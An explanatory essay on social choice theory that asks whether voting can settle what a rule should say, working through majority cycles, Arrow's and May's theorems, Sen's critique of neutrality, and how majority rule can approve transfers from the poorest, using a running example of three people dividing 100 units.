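# Can voting settle what moral and social rules should say, or only how they are chosen?

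## What would it mean for a vote to settle the substance of a rule?

Social choice theory is the study of aggregation, which means combining the votes, rankings or judgements of a group's members into one collective result. The French mathematicians Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet founded the subject in the late eighteenth century, when they compared methods of voting. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Economists, political scientists and philosophers now use it to compare electoral systems, to determine when a committee's decisions are consistent with one another, and to ask whether one state of society is better than another.

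Groups also vote on rules, as when a legislature votes on a tax code or a club on its terms of membership. The result decides which rule is in force, but people disagree about whether it decides anything more. Some think a fair vote determines what the rule ought to require, at least for the people who took part. Others think a rule can win every vote and still be bad, because what it ought to require depends on reasons that voting cannot change. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "preference" and "settle", and a small example is enough to distinguish those meanings.

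### The form and the substance of a rule

Suppose three people, A, B and C, must adopt a rule for dividing 100 units of a good that all of them want. A now holds 40 units, B 35 and C 25, or (40, 35, 25) for short. They could let everyone keep what they hold, divide the units by hours worked, or divide them by household size.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present holdings | 40 | 35 | 25 |
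| Divide by hours worked | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Divide by size of household | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The substance of a rule is what it requires, permits or forbids, and who gains or loses by it. Everything in the table is substance. The form of a rule is how the group chooses it, together with features such as generality and publicity that do not depend on what it requires. "Divide by hours worked" is general because it names nobody, while "Give B 45 units" is not, even though both would leave B with the same amount this year. A rule that only A has read lacks publicity, whatever it requires.

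An outsider could check all of this without any opinion on whether hours matter more than households. Likewise, C gets 20 units under one rule and 30 under another whether the three chose by a show of hands, by lot or by A's decree. Procedure and content are not completely separate, because requiring rules to be general excludes some contents, such as a clause that favours B by name. But it excludes none of the three rules in the table, which are the ones A, B and C are arguing about.

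### Counting the votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines majority rule between two options as a sum, in which each vote for the first option counts as +1 and each vote for the second as −1. The first option wins if the total is above zero, the second wins if it is below zero, and a total of zero is a tie. Only the votes enter the sum, but majority rule is one of many possible methods, so the choice of majority rule itself needs a defence. Three people voting on two options can produce eight patterns of votes, and if a tie counts as a possible result, there are 6,561 ways to assign results to those patterns.

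With three options, the obvious extension is to compare them in pairs. Suppose A, B and C each rank the rules by the share they would receive. Keeping present holdings then beats division by hours, because A and C both get more that way. Division by hours beats division by household with the votes of A and B, and division by household beats keeping present holdings with the votes of B and C.

Condorcet described this pattern, a majority cycle, in 1785. In its general form, one third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the last third z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is circular. No rule in the table beats both of its rivals. If the three people vote on two of the rules first and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins.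 Arrow later proved that similar problems affect many voting methods other than majority rule.

Some sets of rankings produce no cycle. Suppose C comes to think that long hours deserve their reward, and now ranks division by household first, division by hours second and present holdings last. Division by hours then beats both other rules. But C now ranks a rule that leaves C with 20 units above one that leaves C with 25, so C can no longer be ranking the rules by what is good for C.

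### What a preference stands for

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen warned in 1977 against using one general framework for every exercise in social choice, and thought Arrow's framework inadequate for combining people's interests. On Sen's distinctions, a "preference" can be a ballot, an interest or a moral judgement. In the vote between present holdings and division by hours, where A and C defeat B two to one, each person's preference could be read in any of these three ways.

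If the preferences are ballots, the tally means only that two people marked one option and one person marked the other. The result stands as long as the count was honest, even if C misread the proposal or traded the vote for a favour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a bare ranking is easiest to defend on this reading, since a voting method can reasonably rely on what voters submit.

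On the second reading, the tally summarizes who does well. Compared with division by hours, present holdings leave A and C each 5 units better off and B 10 units worse off. The tally shows that two people do better and one does worse, but not by how much. It also leaves out how badly each of them needs the units, which the table does not show either. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traced this loss of information to a change in economics. The utilitarians who followed Jeremy Bentham had compared one person's gains with another's losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis, which left only each person's own ranking. Sen pointed out that, for analysis, welfare rankings without comparisons between people are much like voting information. An economist who uses them to measure the good of a society is in effect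 holding an election in which nobody can record how much they stand to gain or lose.

If we read the same votes as moral judgements, they mean that two people out of three think present holdings ought to stand. We can then ask whether they are right and why they think so, and B can try to change their minds. The sizes of the gains and losses matter again, now as reasons that a voter may or may not find weighty. It is also no longer puzzling that someone would vote against their own interest.

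The ballots look identical in all three cases, which makes mixtures hard to detect. If A votes to gain 5 extra units and C votes out of respect for established possession, the count of two adds a report of advantage to an opinion about fairness, and it is not obvious what the total measures. Some evidence from political science suggests that real voters lean towards judgement. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Thomas Mulligan cites findings that citizens mostly choose the candidates and policies they believe to be good for the country, and he infers that they share a goal. The findings don't establish this, because two voters can both aim at the good of the country and mean different things by it, much as B and C may both want a fair division and disagree on whether fairness depends on hours or households.

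### Three senses of "settle"

A vote can settle a matter by picking one option to act on. A, B and C need some rule before they can hand out the units, and a coin toss or lottery would pick one as well as a ballot. Majority voting sometimes does worse, because when majority preferences form a cycle, no option wins until somebody fixes the order in which the options come up.

A vote can also settle a matter by binding those who lost. B still thinks division by hours is the better rule, but has a duty to go along with the one that won. Picking a rule is not enough to create that duty. If a stranger picked a rule for dividing the 100 units by tossing a coin, B would have no duty to follow it. Nor is it enough that people generally follow the rule. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that the rule that one must do what one has promised exists in a society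 when people more or less regularly act on it, and that whether the practice is just is a separate matter. Rawls also held that even consent to a clearly unjust institution creates no obligation. In his view, whether a rule binds depends partly on its substance, so even a flawless vote would not be enough.

The strongest claim is that a vote settles which rule is right, either by making it right or only by showing that it is. Mulligan gives an example of each. In the first, friends who want different restaurants vote on where to eat. Nobody is mistaken in wanting noodles, so once everyone has had a fair say, there is no further question about which restaurant is the right choice. In the second, doctors disagree about which of two treatments will save a patient. Only one treatment works, however they vote, so the vote is worth having only if voting tends to lead them to the one that works.

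The doctors' case shows that equality of votes need not matter much when there is a right answer. Two junior doctors each have a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and a specialist has an 85 per cent chance. If their errors are independent, the best method weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the doctor's chance of being right. The juniors get a weight of 0.847 each and the specialist 1.73, slightly more than the two juniors together, so the group should do what the specialist recommends. In Mulligan's view, the juniors have no complaint, because the patient's life is what counts. The patient gains little, however, since a plain majority of the three would choose correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the specialist alone.

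Mulligan thinks that most political disputes, and perhaps all of them, resemble the doctors' problem. Even a choice between a library and a ballet company has a right answer once the residents agree to fund whichever makes the city happier. Where they share no such specific aim, he argues, a very general one is enough, and everybody wants the just policy. But while hospitals can estimate how reliable each doctor is by counting the patients who survive, A, B and C can all agree to adopt the just division and still have no record from which to estimate whose sense of justice is reliable. The formula cannot be applied without those estimates. Mulligan himself accepts that there may be conflicts between goods that no common standard can rank, and he thinks the model of a search for truth clearly does not fit them.

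One of his arguments does not depend on how many disputes have right answers. In it, Sally has studied abortion as carefully as anyone could and has reached a firm view. She expects a majority to choose the opposite policy, but she may still turn down the power to impose her own by decree, because she thinks the majority is more likely than she is to be right overall. Sally accepts the result and keeps her opinion, so a vote can bind someone without persuading them that the winning rule is correct. However, her reason for accepting the procedure is its record of finding correct answers.

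### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls classified procedures to address whether a procedure can make its outcome right. He sorted them by whether there is a standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

Several people want to divide a cake and agree that equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts the cake gets the last slice and wants as large a slice as possible, that person will cut equally. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice because the standard of equal slices exists before the procedure begins, and the procedure is certain to satisfy it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

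A criminal trial also has an independent standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. No set of rules guarantees this result, because a judge and jury can follow the law exactly and still convict an innocent person. This is imperfect procedural justice, and people who speak of a miscarriage of justice assume that the independent standard exists.

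Fair gambling is Rawls's example of pure procedural justice. People bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and no bet favours either side on average. However the money ends up distributed, the result is fair, and there is no other test of its fairness. According to the entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the justice of the outcomes justifies the procedure in the cake and trial cases, while in gambling the procedure makes the outcome just.

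Rawls attached two conditions to the gambling case. First, people must actually play. Almost any distribution could have come out of some series of fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, almost any distribution would be just. Second, the circumstances in which they play must be fair. If A, B and C bet with their units and finish at (10, 60, 30), nobody has a complaint about the betting, but C may still have one about having started with 25, because betting preserves any unfairness that was there at the start. So even gambling, the best candidate for a procedure that makes its own outcomes right, depends on a substantive judgement that the starting circumstances were fair, which the betting did not produce.

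A vote on the three rules could be like the trial or like the gambling, and the voting procedure looks the same either way. Rawls noted that a utilitarian has a standard for every distribution, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and must treat all institutions as more or less imperfect means to it. Someone who thinks that no such standard exists can treat the vote as pure procedure, but must then accept that B and C were appealing to a standard that doesn't exist when B argued before the vote that hours deserve reward, and C that larger households need more. A middle position is also possible. Rawls himself said that a fair system makes distributive shares just, but only within a certain range, so a standard of justice might rule out some divisions and leave the vote to choose among the rest.

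People hold four main positions on what voting can do. The strictest proceduralists believe that when people disagree about substance, a fair vote is the only possible settlement. Their opponents reply that a vote decides only which rule is in force, and that whether the rule is right is open to argument before and after the vote. Sen thinks the problem is that votes carry too little information, and that a group can reach reasoned judgements about substance if it also considers how much different people gain and lose. Others think deliberation can supply what votes lack. The Inquirer's *Social choice and social welfare* combines the last two positions, calling for a richer informational base and more "interactive public reasoning".

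## Why does Arrow's theorem leave voting rules blind to content?

Majority voting produced a cycle over the three ways of dividing 100 units, so A, B and C might look for a better method. Borda, Condorcet and their successors studied the faults of one voting method at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that a good method ought to have and asked which methods have them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no method has them all when there are more than two options.

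Arrow's theorem is best known for the last step of its proof, which shows that one person must be a dictator. An earlier step bears more directly on whether a vote can settle what a rule should say. It shows that Arrow's conditions exclude methods that treat proposals differently because of their content, even though none of the conditions mentions content.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow began with a fixed group of people, numbered 1 to n, and a fixed set X of options, such as candidates, tax codes or distributions of income. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties. We write x Rᵢ y when person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y when person i strictly prefers x to y. A social welfare function, f, turns each list of individual rankings into one collective ranking, R, and we write x P y when the group strictly prefers x to y.

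Since R has to be a ranking, it must compare every pair of options and it must be transitive, so a group that ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. Arrow built this requirement into his definition of f. The other four conditions are these:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method gives a result whatever rankings people have | f is defined for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings of X |
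| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Of all the things people's rankings contain, only their order of x and y can affect how the group ranks x and y | If every i ranks x and y the same way in (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R₁*, …, Rₙ*), then R and R* rank x and y the same way |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no person j such that, for every list and all x and y, x Pⱼ y implies x P y |

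Unrestricted domain concerns the variety of rankings, not the variety of options. Three options have 13 possible rankings if we count ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 different lists of rankings, and f needs a result for each one. Arrow required this because a group chooses its method before it knows what its members want. Unless the group already knows something about their tastes, the method has to work for any rankings they might have.

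A "dictator" in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who always adopts the ranking of whichever colleague sits closest. Under majority voting Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he leads nobody. Unrestricted domain rules out such cases because it includes combinations of rankings in which the dictator disagrees with everybody else and still wins.

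Arrow described his conditions as value judgements that express the doctrines of citizens' sovereignty and rationality. Someone who rejects a condition therefore disagrees with him about values rather than making a logical error.

### Sen's proof

Sen's short proof has two steps, the spread of decisiveness and the contraction of decisive sets (Piggins 2017, *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*). A set of people G is decisive over x against y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever everyone in G strictly prefers x to y, whatever the others prefer.

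The three division rules make the first step easier to follow. Suppose A, B and C agree on a special clause that lets A's ranking decide between present holdings and division by hours, because A holds the most units now. They plan to use some other method for every other pair. A ranks present holdings first, hours second and household last. B ranks hours first, household second and present holdings last. Suppose C now shares B's ranking.

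The clause puts present holdings above hours. All three people prefer hours to household, so by the Pareto principle the group does too. Transitivity then puts present holdings above household, even though only A prefers that order and B and C prefer the reverse. By independence, the group's order of these two options cannot depend on where anyone placed hours. A must therefore win whenever A prefers present holdings to household and B and C disagree, even though the clause was meant only for present holdings and hours.

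The general argument has the same shape. Let G be decisive over x against y, and take any other two options, a and b. Consider the lists on which everyone in G ranks a above x, x above y and y above b, while everyone outside G ranks a above x and y above b. We leave open how the outsiders rank a against b. Then:

- a P x, by the Pareto principle;
- x P y, because G is decisive over x against y;
- y P b, by the Pareto principle;
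- a P b, by transitivity.

The outsiders could all have ranked b above a, since our requirements allow an order such as y, b, a, x. By independence, the group's order of a and b can depend only on how people order those two options, and only the members of G had to prefer a to b. So G is decisive over a against b. Shorter chains cover pairs that share an option with the original pair. If G is decisive over x against y, then it is decisive over x against z, then over y against z, and then over y against x, the original pair reversed.

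The second step starts with a decisive set G of at least two members, divided into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Everyone in G₁ ranks x above both y and z, and everyone in G₂ ranks both x and z above y. All of G prefers x to y, so x P y. If the whole group ranks x above z however people outside G₁ rank those two options, then G₁ is decisive over x against z, because only its members had to prefer x to z. If in some case the whole group instead ranks z at least as high as x, then z R x and x P y together give z P y. Only the members of G₂ had to prefer z to y, so G₂ is decisive over z against y. Either way, a smaller set is decisive over one pair, and by the first step it is decisive over every pair.

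The Pareto principle makes the whole group decisive. When a decisive group is divided in two, one of the parts is also decisive. If the group is finite, repeating this division eventually leaves one person whose strict preferences always prevail, which the non-dictatorship condition forbids.

### Where the content drops out

After the first step, a group that can outvote the others on one pair of options can outvote them on every pair. Cato describes this as a structure of decisiveness that does not vary across pairs, and notes that most proofs of the theorem rely on it. This is neutrality, meaning the result depends on who supports each option and never on what the option is. Suppose two states of society differ only in the colour of a fence, and two others differ only in whether B has enough to eat. If A and C can outvote B about the fence, they can outvote B about the food.

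Sen stressed that the restriction to methods of the voting type is part of what Arrow proved, not something he assumed. Sen called neutrality "a somewhat flattering name for what is after all only an informational restriction". The name is flattering because "neutral" ordinarily suggests fairness, as in a neutral umpire, whereas a neutral method in this sense only lacks the information it would need to treat food and fences differently.

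Taken one at a time, Arrow's conditions allow a rule to consider the content of the options. For example, an official could ignore everyone's wishes and rank the states of society by how equal incomes are. This method satisfies unrestricted domain because it gives a result for every list of individual rankings. It also satisfies independence because its result never changes with people's preferences. Independence also lets a club use a simple majority to choose its menu and a three-quarters majority to expel a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the freedom to "shift gears" between pairs of options. Only a stronger condition, which it calls strong neutrality, would require the club to treat the two pairs alike.

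The Pareto principle comes closest to excluding content by itself, because when everyone prefers one option to another, nothing about the options can override that preference. But it doesn't apply to any pair on which even one person dissents. For those pairs, content is excluded only by the conditions together. The Pareto principle ranks the original pair relative to new options, and transitivity combines these rankings into a result about the new options. Independence makes that result hold even when people rank the new options differently relative to the original pair. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the method must handle the lists the argument needs.

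The content of the options can still matter a little when there are ties. Suppose the group follows A's ranking and, wherever A is indifferent, puts the more equal division first. This method satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, and it uses information about what the options are only where A is indifferent.

Relaxing the demand for a full ranking does not make a voting method sensitive to content. Piggins points out that the first step needs only quasi-transitivity, which means that strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. The second step needs full transitivity. So a group can avoid a dictator by allowing ties that are not transitive, but its method will still be neutral about who can overrule whom. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the remaining methods are oligarchies, in which a set of people gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto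 any strict group preference contrary to their own. If A, B and C are all in the oligarchy and rank the three rules by their own shares, someone uses a veto in every comparison and all three rules tie.

The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had a more direct way to avoid the result. They thought a judgement of social welfare needed only the list of rankings people actually have, and didn't have to be consistent with the judgements made for other lists. Independence compares different lists, so Arrow's proof cannot start with only one. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single list, but they had to assume neutrality. Samuelson ridiculed that assumption with an example about redistributing chocolate. Someone who shares his view can simply reject neutrality in the single-list theorems, but in Arrow's version they have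 to choose which of several plausible conditions to give up.

### May's theorem

Kenneth May, an American mathematician, also put neutrality among his premises. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options, x and y. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, sets out the result with Dᵢ for person i's vote, which is again 1 for x and −1 for y, with 0 now standing for indifference. The group's decision f(D₁, …, Dₙ) takes the same three values, and May required four things of it:

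- It gives exactly one result for every list of votes.
- Anonymity: exchanging votes between people does not change the result.
- Neutrality: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ), so reversing every vote reverses the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is x or a tie and someone's vote moves towards x, the result is x.

Majority rule is the only method that satisfies all four conditions. If equal numbers favoured x and y and a method selected x, then by neutrality it would have to select y when every vote was reversed. But the reversed list has just as many votes on each side as the original, so by anonymity the result must still be x. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for x then breaks the tie in favour of x, and further votes for x cannot undo the result. By neutrality, the same holds for y.

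With only two options, we can drop neutrality and keep the other conditions. In Hansen's example, x wins if it has more than twice as many votes as y, exactly twice as many is a tie, and otherwise y wins. If nine people vote five to four for x, majority rule selects x but this rule selects y. At seven to two, both select x. The rule treats voters equally and responds to their votes, but it favours y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a bias may be justified, as when a jury presumes that the defendant is innocent. Requiring more votes to convict than to acquit builds a substantive judgement into the jury's procedure, that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

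This rule also satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, because there are no other pairs to which the special treatment of y could spread. With a third option, the argument about A's special clause applies again. So voting methods in general do not have to be blind to content. But a group that insists on a consistent ranking of three or more options, and on Arrow's other conditions, loses the freedom a jury has to treat options differently because of their content.

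May thought that studying two options was enough, since a group's choices between pairs would determine its whole pattern of choice. Arrow objected in 1963 that this holds only if those choices are transitive. When they form a majority cycle, they do not determine a choice from the full set of options. He added that with more than two options, several methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and methods that add up points for places in a ranking. Sen commented that theorists single out one method by adding conditions until only one remains, and that the next condition is then likely to leave none. For example, May's conditions leave only majority rule for two options, and requiring a consistent ranking of three options rules it out.

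### Giving up independence

Almost every familiar method for choosing among three or more options violates independence. Under plurality voting, for example, the option with the most first places wins. Suppose 34 per cent of voters rank x first, y second and z third, 33 per cent rank them y, z, x, and 33 per cent rank them z, y, x. Then x wins, although 66 per cent of voters rank it last. If the last group moved y above z, y would beat x with 66 per cent of the first places, even though no voter had changed their ranking of x against y.

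Opinions differ on how bad this is. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because methods that violate it give voters strong reasons to misreport their preferences, as the last group in the example would have. Gerry Mackie thinks the word "irrelevant" has misled people. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would require the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and relevant in any ordinary sense.

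Plurality voting is as neutral as majority rule. If every voter swapped x and y on the ballot, x and y would swap places in the result. The Borda count, which scores each option by its position in every voter's ranking, is neutral in the same way. These methods use more of the information in people's rankings, but they still use no information about the options themselves.

Marc Fleurbaey, an economist, uses the extra information in a way that does bring in content. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. An allocation is envy-free if each person likes their own basket at least as much as the other's. Someone proposes to take one apple and one orange from Bob and give them to Ann. Both want more fruit, so Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it, whatever their other tastes. But those tastes determine which allocation is envy-free. If both are indifferent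 between the two original baskets, the original allocation is envy-free and the transfer would make Bob envy Ann. If both are instead indifferent between the two baskets after the transfer, only the proposed allocation is envy-free. A method that favours envy-free allocations must therefore reject the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second, although Ann and Bob have the same preferences about the transfer in both.

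This violates independence, since the result depends on how Ann and Bob rank a third allocation, in which they swap baskets. It also departs from neutrality, because whoever applies the method must know what is in the baskets to find that third allocation, and must already have decided that the absence of envy is good.

We could also keep independence and ask voters for grades instead of rankings. Suppose A grades present holdings good, hours acceptable and household poor. B grades hours good, household acceptable and present holdings poor. C grades household good, present holdings poor and hours terrible. These grades imply the same three rankings that produced the majority cycle. But ranking each option by its median grade avoids a cycle, because hours and household are both acceptable and present holdings are poor. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies Arrow's conditions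 once we restate them for grades, though Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that a closely related impossibility arises if people apply very different standards in awarding grades. Arrow himself acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. Grades provide more information about voters' opinions, but the method is still neutral, so an option that everyone grades excellent ranks at the top, whatever it is.

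### Restricting the domain

Arrow thought a method did not always have to handle every possible ranking. If people judge states of society solely by their own consumption, he wrote, the method need only work for rankings of that kind. But this restriction does little to prevent cycles in majority voting. A, B and C produced a cycle because each ranked the rules by their own share, and Sen observes that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each wants the largest slice. He expects much more coherence when a whole electorate is outraged at the same thing, such as a government's failure to prevent a famine.

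Other restrictions do prevent cycles in majority voting, as when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, meaning that their rankings all fit along one line. In 1969, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik identified the necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent majority decisions, and Sen notes that many actual situations would easily violate them. Small restrictions don't help, because typical proofs of the impossibility need only three options that people might rank in any order.

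To restrict the domain, somebody has to judge which rankings are admissible. Arrow meant this as a prediction about which rankings could turn up, given what we know about the people. Such a prediction can be wrong. If the group had adopted a method that works only for selfish voters, the method would have given no result once C stopped ranking the rules by C's own share. The judgement can also be a prohibition, as when the organisers of a vote refuse to count rankings they consider wicked. That brings substance into the procedure, but only the organisers' view of it, which they formed before counting any votes. In both cases majority voting itself remains neutral, and the restriction only removes the lists on which it would have produced a cycle.

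### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that neutrality discredits all of social choice theory. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he complained that social choice theorists want to rank options morally without mentioning what the options are. He imagined a group with three options: murder every outsider, murder every outsider over six feet tall, or murder nobody. Every member likes the first option best. Caplan takes it as obvious that the group should murder nobody, and that any method with a different result is wrong.

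Caplan's example, in which everyone in a group prefers a massacre to no murder at all, was aimed at non-imposition. This condition, in the version of Arrow's theorem he quoted, requires that every possible collective ranking result from some list of individual rankings. If murdering nobody must always come first, some collective rankings are ruled out whatever people want. The example is equally damaging to the Pareto principle, which would require the group to rank the massacre above no murder because every member does. Arrow thought that principle was "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Caplan's objection doesn't depend on such a philosophy, because he would deny people only one thing, murder, and would do so because of what it is.

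The people who would die are not members of the group, so they have no vote. Giving them votes would end the unanimity, but it would not save them if the group outnumbered them. Unanimity is also suspect when it rests on false beliefs. For example, two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and those beliefs cannot both be true.

Caplan does not need to drop the Pareto principle altogether. A fixed ranking with "murder nobody" at the top satisfies Arrow's other conditions, but it also fixes everything else in advance. Caplan wants to fix only the ban, so the group would need a method for deciding the rest. If three or more options remain and the group wants its method for ranking them to meet Arrow's conditions, the theorem still applies.

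Caplan attributed a reply along these lines to his colleague Alex Tabarrok. On this view, social choice theory is about choosing among morally acceptable options, so the group first removes the two murderous proposals and then considers how to vote on the rest. Caplan accepted this, though he suspected that few options would remain. He added that it demotes social choice theorists from moral architects to "moral interior decorators", leaving the harder work to philosophers such as Robert Nozick.

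Some of his readers thought the reply too obvious to state, since morality, a constitution or a club's by-laws always limit what a vote can decide. One asked what system other than a dictatorship could exclude every immoral option, and how anyone would know that the dictator chose well. Another, John Thacker, argued that no moral philosophy will ever convince everybody, so people need ground rules they can accept as fair before they know what the choices will be. That is a good reason to want a neutral method for settling disputes, but not a reason to think the massacre would be right if it won.

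Tabarrok's division of labour works well for murder because nearly everyone agrees on which options to delete. It is harder to apply to the 100 units. C may think a rule that leaves C with 20 units is morally unacceptable, while B thinks the same of any rule that ignores hours worked. If the three vote on which options are acceptable, that vote is as blind to content as any other. Otherwise, somebody has to judge the substance of the rules.

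## Why can majority rule approve taking from the poorest?

Of the 100 units, A holds 40, B holds 35, and C, the poorest, holds 25. A could propose taking 10 units from C and splitting them equally with B, which would leave A with 45, B with 40, and C with 15. If everyone votes for whatever gives them more units, A and B outvote C two to one and the proposal passes.

C could instead propose taking 10 units from A and giving 5 each to B and C. The result would be (30, 40, 30), the same division that the rule based on household size produces. B and C would vote for the proposal and A against, so it would also pass by two to one.

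Most people would see an important difference between A's proposal, which is regressive because it takes from the person who has least, and C's, which is progressive because it takes from the person who has most. But majority rule counts only votes, and each proposal gets two in favour and one against. Sen notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that the method takes no direct account of people's "prosperity or penury", or even of the intensity of their preferences.

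### Two transfers with the same tally

Many other voting methods have the same defect. The ballot on A's proposal becomes the ballot on C's if we swap A's vote with C's and replace one proposal with the other. Neither change affects whether the proposal passes if the method is anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who cast which vote, and neutral, meaning that it doesn't matter what the options are. So any method with both properties must treat the two transfers alike in a vote between present holdings and a single proposal.

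The Borda count uses more of each person's ranking, but it doesn't help here. It gives each person's favourite among the three divisions 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0, and splits the points when someone is indifferent. The regressive division gets 2 points from A and 1.5 from B. The progressive division gets 1.5 from B and 2 from C. They tie at 3.5 points, ahead of present holdings with 2.

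The group could instead require unanimity for any change, which favours the status quo. C would then veto the regressive transfer and A would veto the progressive one. This protects C's 25 units, but it also prevents C from gaining at A's expense. It would protect A just as firmly if A held 98 units and the others held one each.

All of this assumes that everybody votes. Sen points out that people who don't vote have no direct representation in the result, and that low turnout leaves substantial groups, such as African Americans, poorly represented in American politics. If C doesn't vote, the regressive transfer passes by two to none, while the progressive one ties at one to one. So if poor people vote less often than rich people, they can do worse than they would if everybody voted, when majority rule treats the two transfers equally.

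### The majority cycle and the deeper fault

C might hope that another majority will soon reverse the regressive transfer. This can happen, but the reversal may do as much damage as the transfer did:

| Division | Division that beats it | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 35, 25) | (45, 40, 15) | A and B |
| (45, 40, 15) | (0, 70, 30) | B and C |
| (0, 70, 30) | (39, 0, 61) | A and C |
| (39, 0, 61) | (40, 35, 25) | A and B |

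Four votes bring the group back to where it started. A and B each lose everything along the way. No other division is safe either, because two people can always take what the third holds and share it. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0).

Eliminating cycles would not stop majority rule from approving transfers away from the poorest. If present holdings and the regressive transfer are the only options, no cycle can form, yet C still loses 10 units. Sen's complaint concerns this more basic problem. He grants that voting is a natural way to run elections and committees, but questions whether variants of voting are "in the right territory" for judging how well a society is doing. Even with full turnout, he argues, votes give no direct way of comparing one person's well-being with another's, and distributional questions depend on such comparisons.

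### Why Arrow excluded interpersonal comparisons

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or gains more. An example is "C is worse off than A", which is the obvious reason to prefer the progressive transfer. Arrow's framework excludes all such judgements from the collective decision, and this assumption is called noncomparability.

Robbins defended the exclusion in 1938 by arguing that nobody can measure different people's feelings on a common scale, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". By the 1940s, the exclusion was the consensus among economists. Arrow followed it, and in 1951 made the stronger claim that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning".

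Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* describes how economists, to avoid comparing people's welfare, adopted a weaker idea of the best social state, one in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Arrow agreed with Bergson, Samuelson and Oskar Lange that this weaker idea cannot guide policy. Every division of the 100 units meets this standard, because more for one person always means less for another. Present holdings, both transfers, and the division that gives everything to A therefore all meet it.

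Sen doubts that even comparisons of feelings are as hopeless as Robbins supposed. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. We can also be confident of some comparisons without being able to make all of them. Few people would doubt, for example, that the other Romans together lost more from the burning of Rome than the Emperor Nero gained.

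Some comparisons of well-being are easier to understand than others. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, observes that "A is better off than B" makes sense to most people, while "A is three times as well off as B" may not. Someone can doubt the second statement and still accept the first.

C's poverty could still count in the decision without any comparison of feelings, because 25 is less than 40. But incomes are part of the description of the options, so, as Sen notes, neutrality excludes them too.

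### Invariance conditions

To state noncomparability formally, let u(x, i) be the utility, or welfare, of person i in state x. Sen's method takes the whole table of these numbers, u, instead of Arrow's list of rankings, and produces a collective ranking, f(u).

Such a table can contain more than anyone knows. If we write 40 for A and 25 for C, the gap of 15 may mean something or may only reflect how we chose the numbers. An invariance condition lists the changes to the numbers that carry no information. If u′ differs from u only by such changes, then f(u′) must equal f(u). Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such conditions as making some types of information "inadmissible" in judgements of welfare.

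The main cases are these, where every β is positive:

| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Each person's own order of the states | Any increasing change, φᵢ(u), chosen separately for each person |
| Also the sizes of each person's own gains | αᵢ + βᵢu, with α and β chosen separately for each person |
| Levels of welfare between people | Any increasing change, φ(u), the same for everyone |
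| Gains and losses between people | αᵢ + βu, with the same β for everyone |
| Both levels and gains between people | α + βu, with the same α and β for everyone |

The first two rows are forms of noncomparability. In both, we may add 1,000 to C's utility, and only C's, in every state. C then has the highest numbers in the table, but the collective ranking must stay the same, so it cannot depend on C being the worst off. We may also multiply or divide C's utilities by 1,000, which makes C's loss of 10 units look enormous or trivial beside the gains of A and B. The ranking must again stay the same, so it cannot depend on how C's loss compares in size with those gains.

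The second row describes cardinal utility, which records whether C's step from 15 to 25 units is worth more to C than the step from 25 to 35. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when this information is added to each person's ranking.

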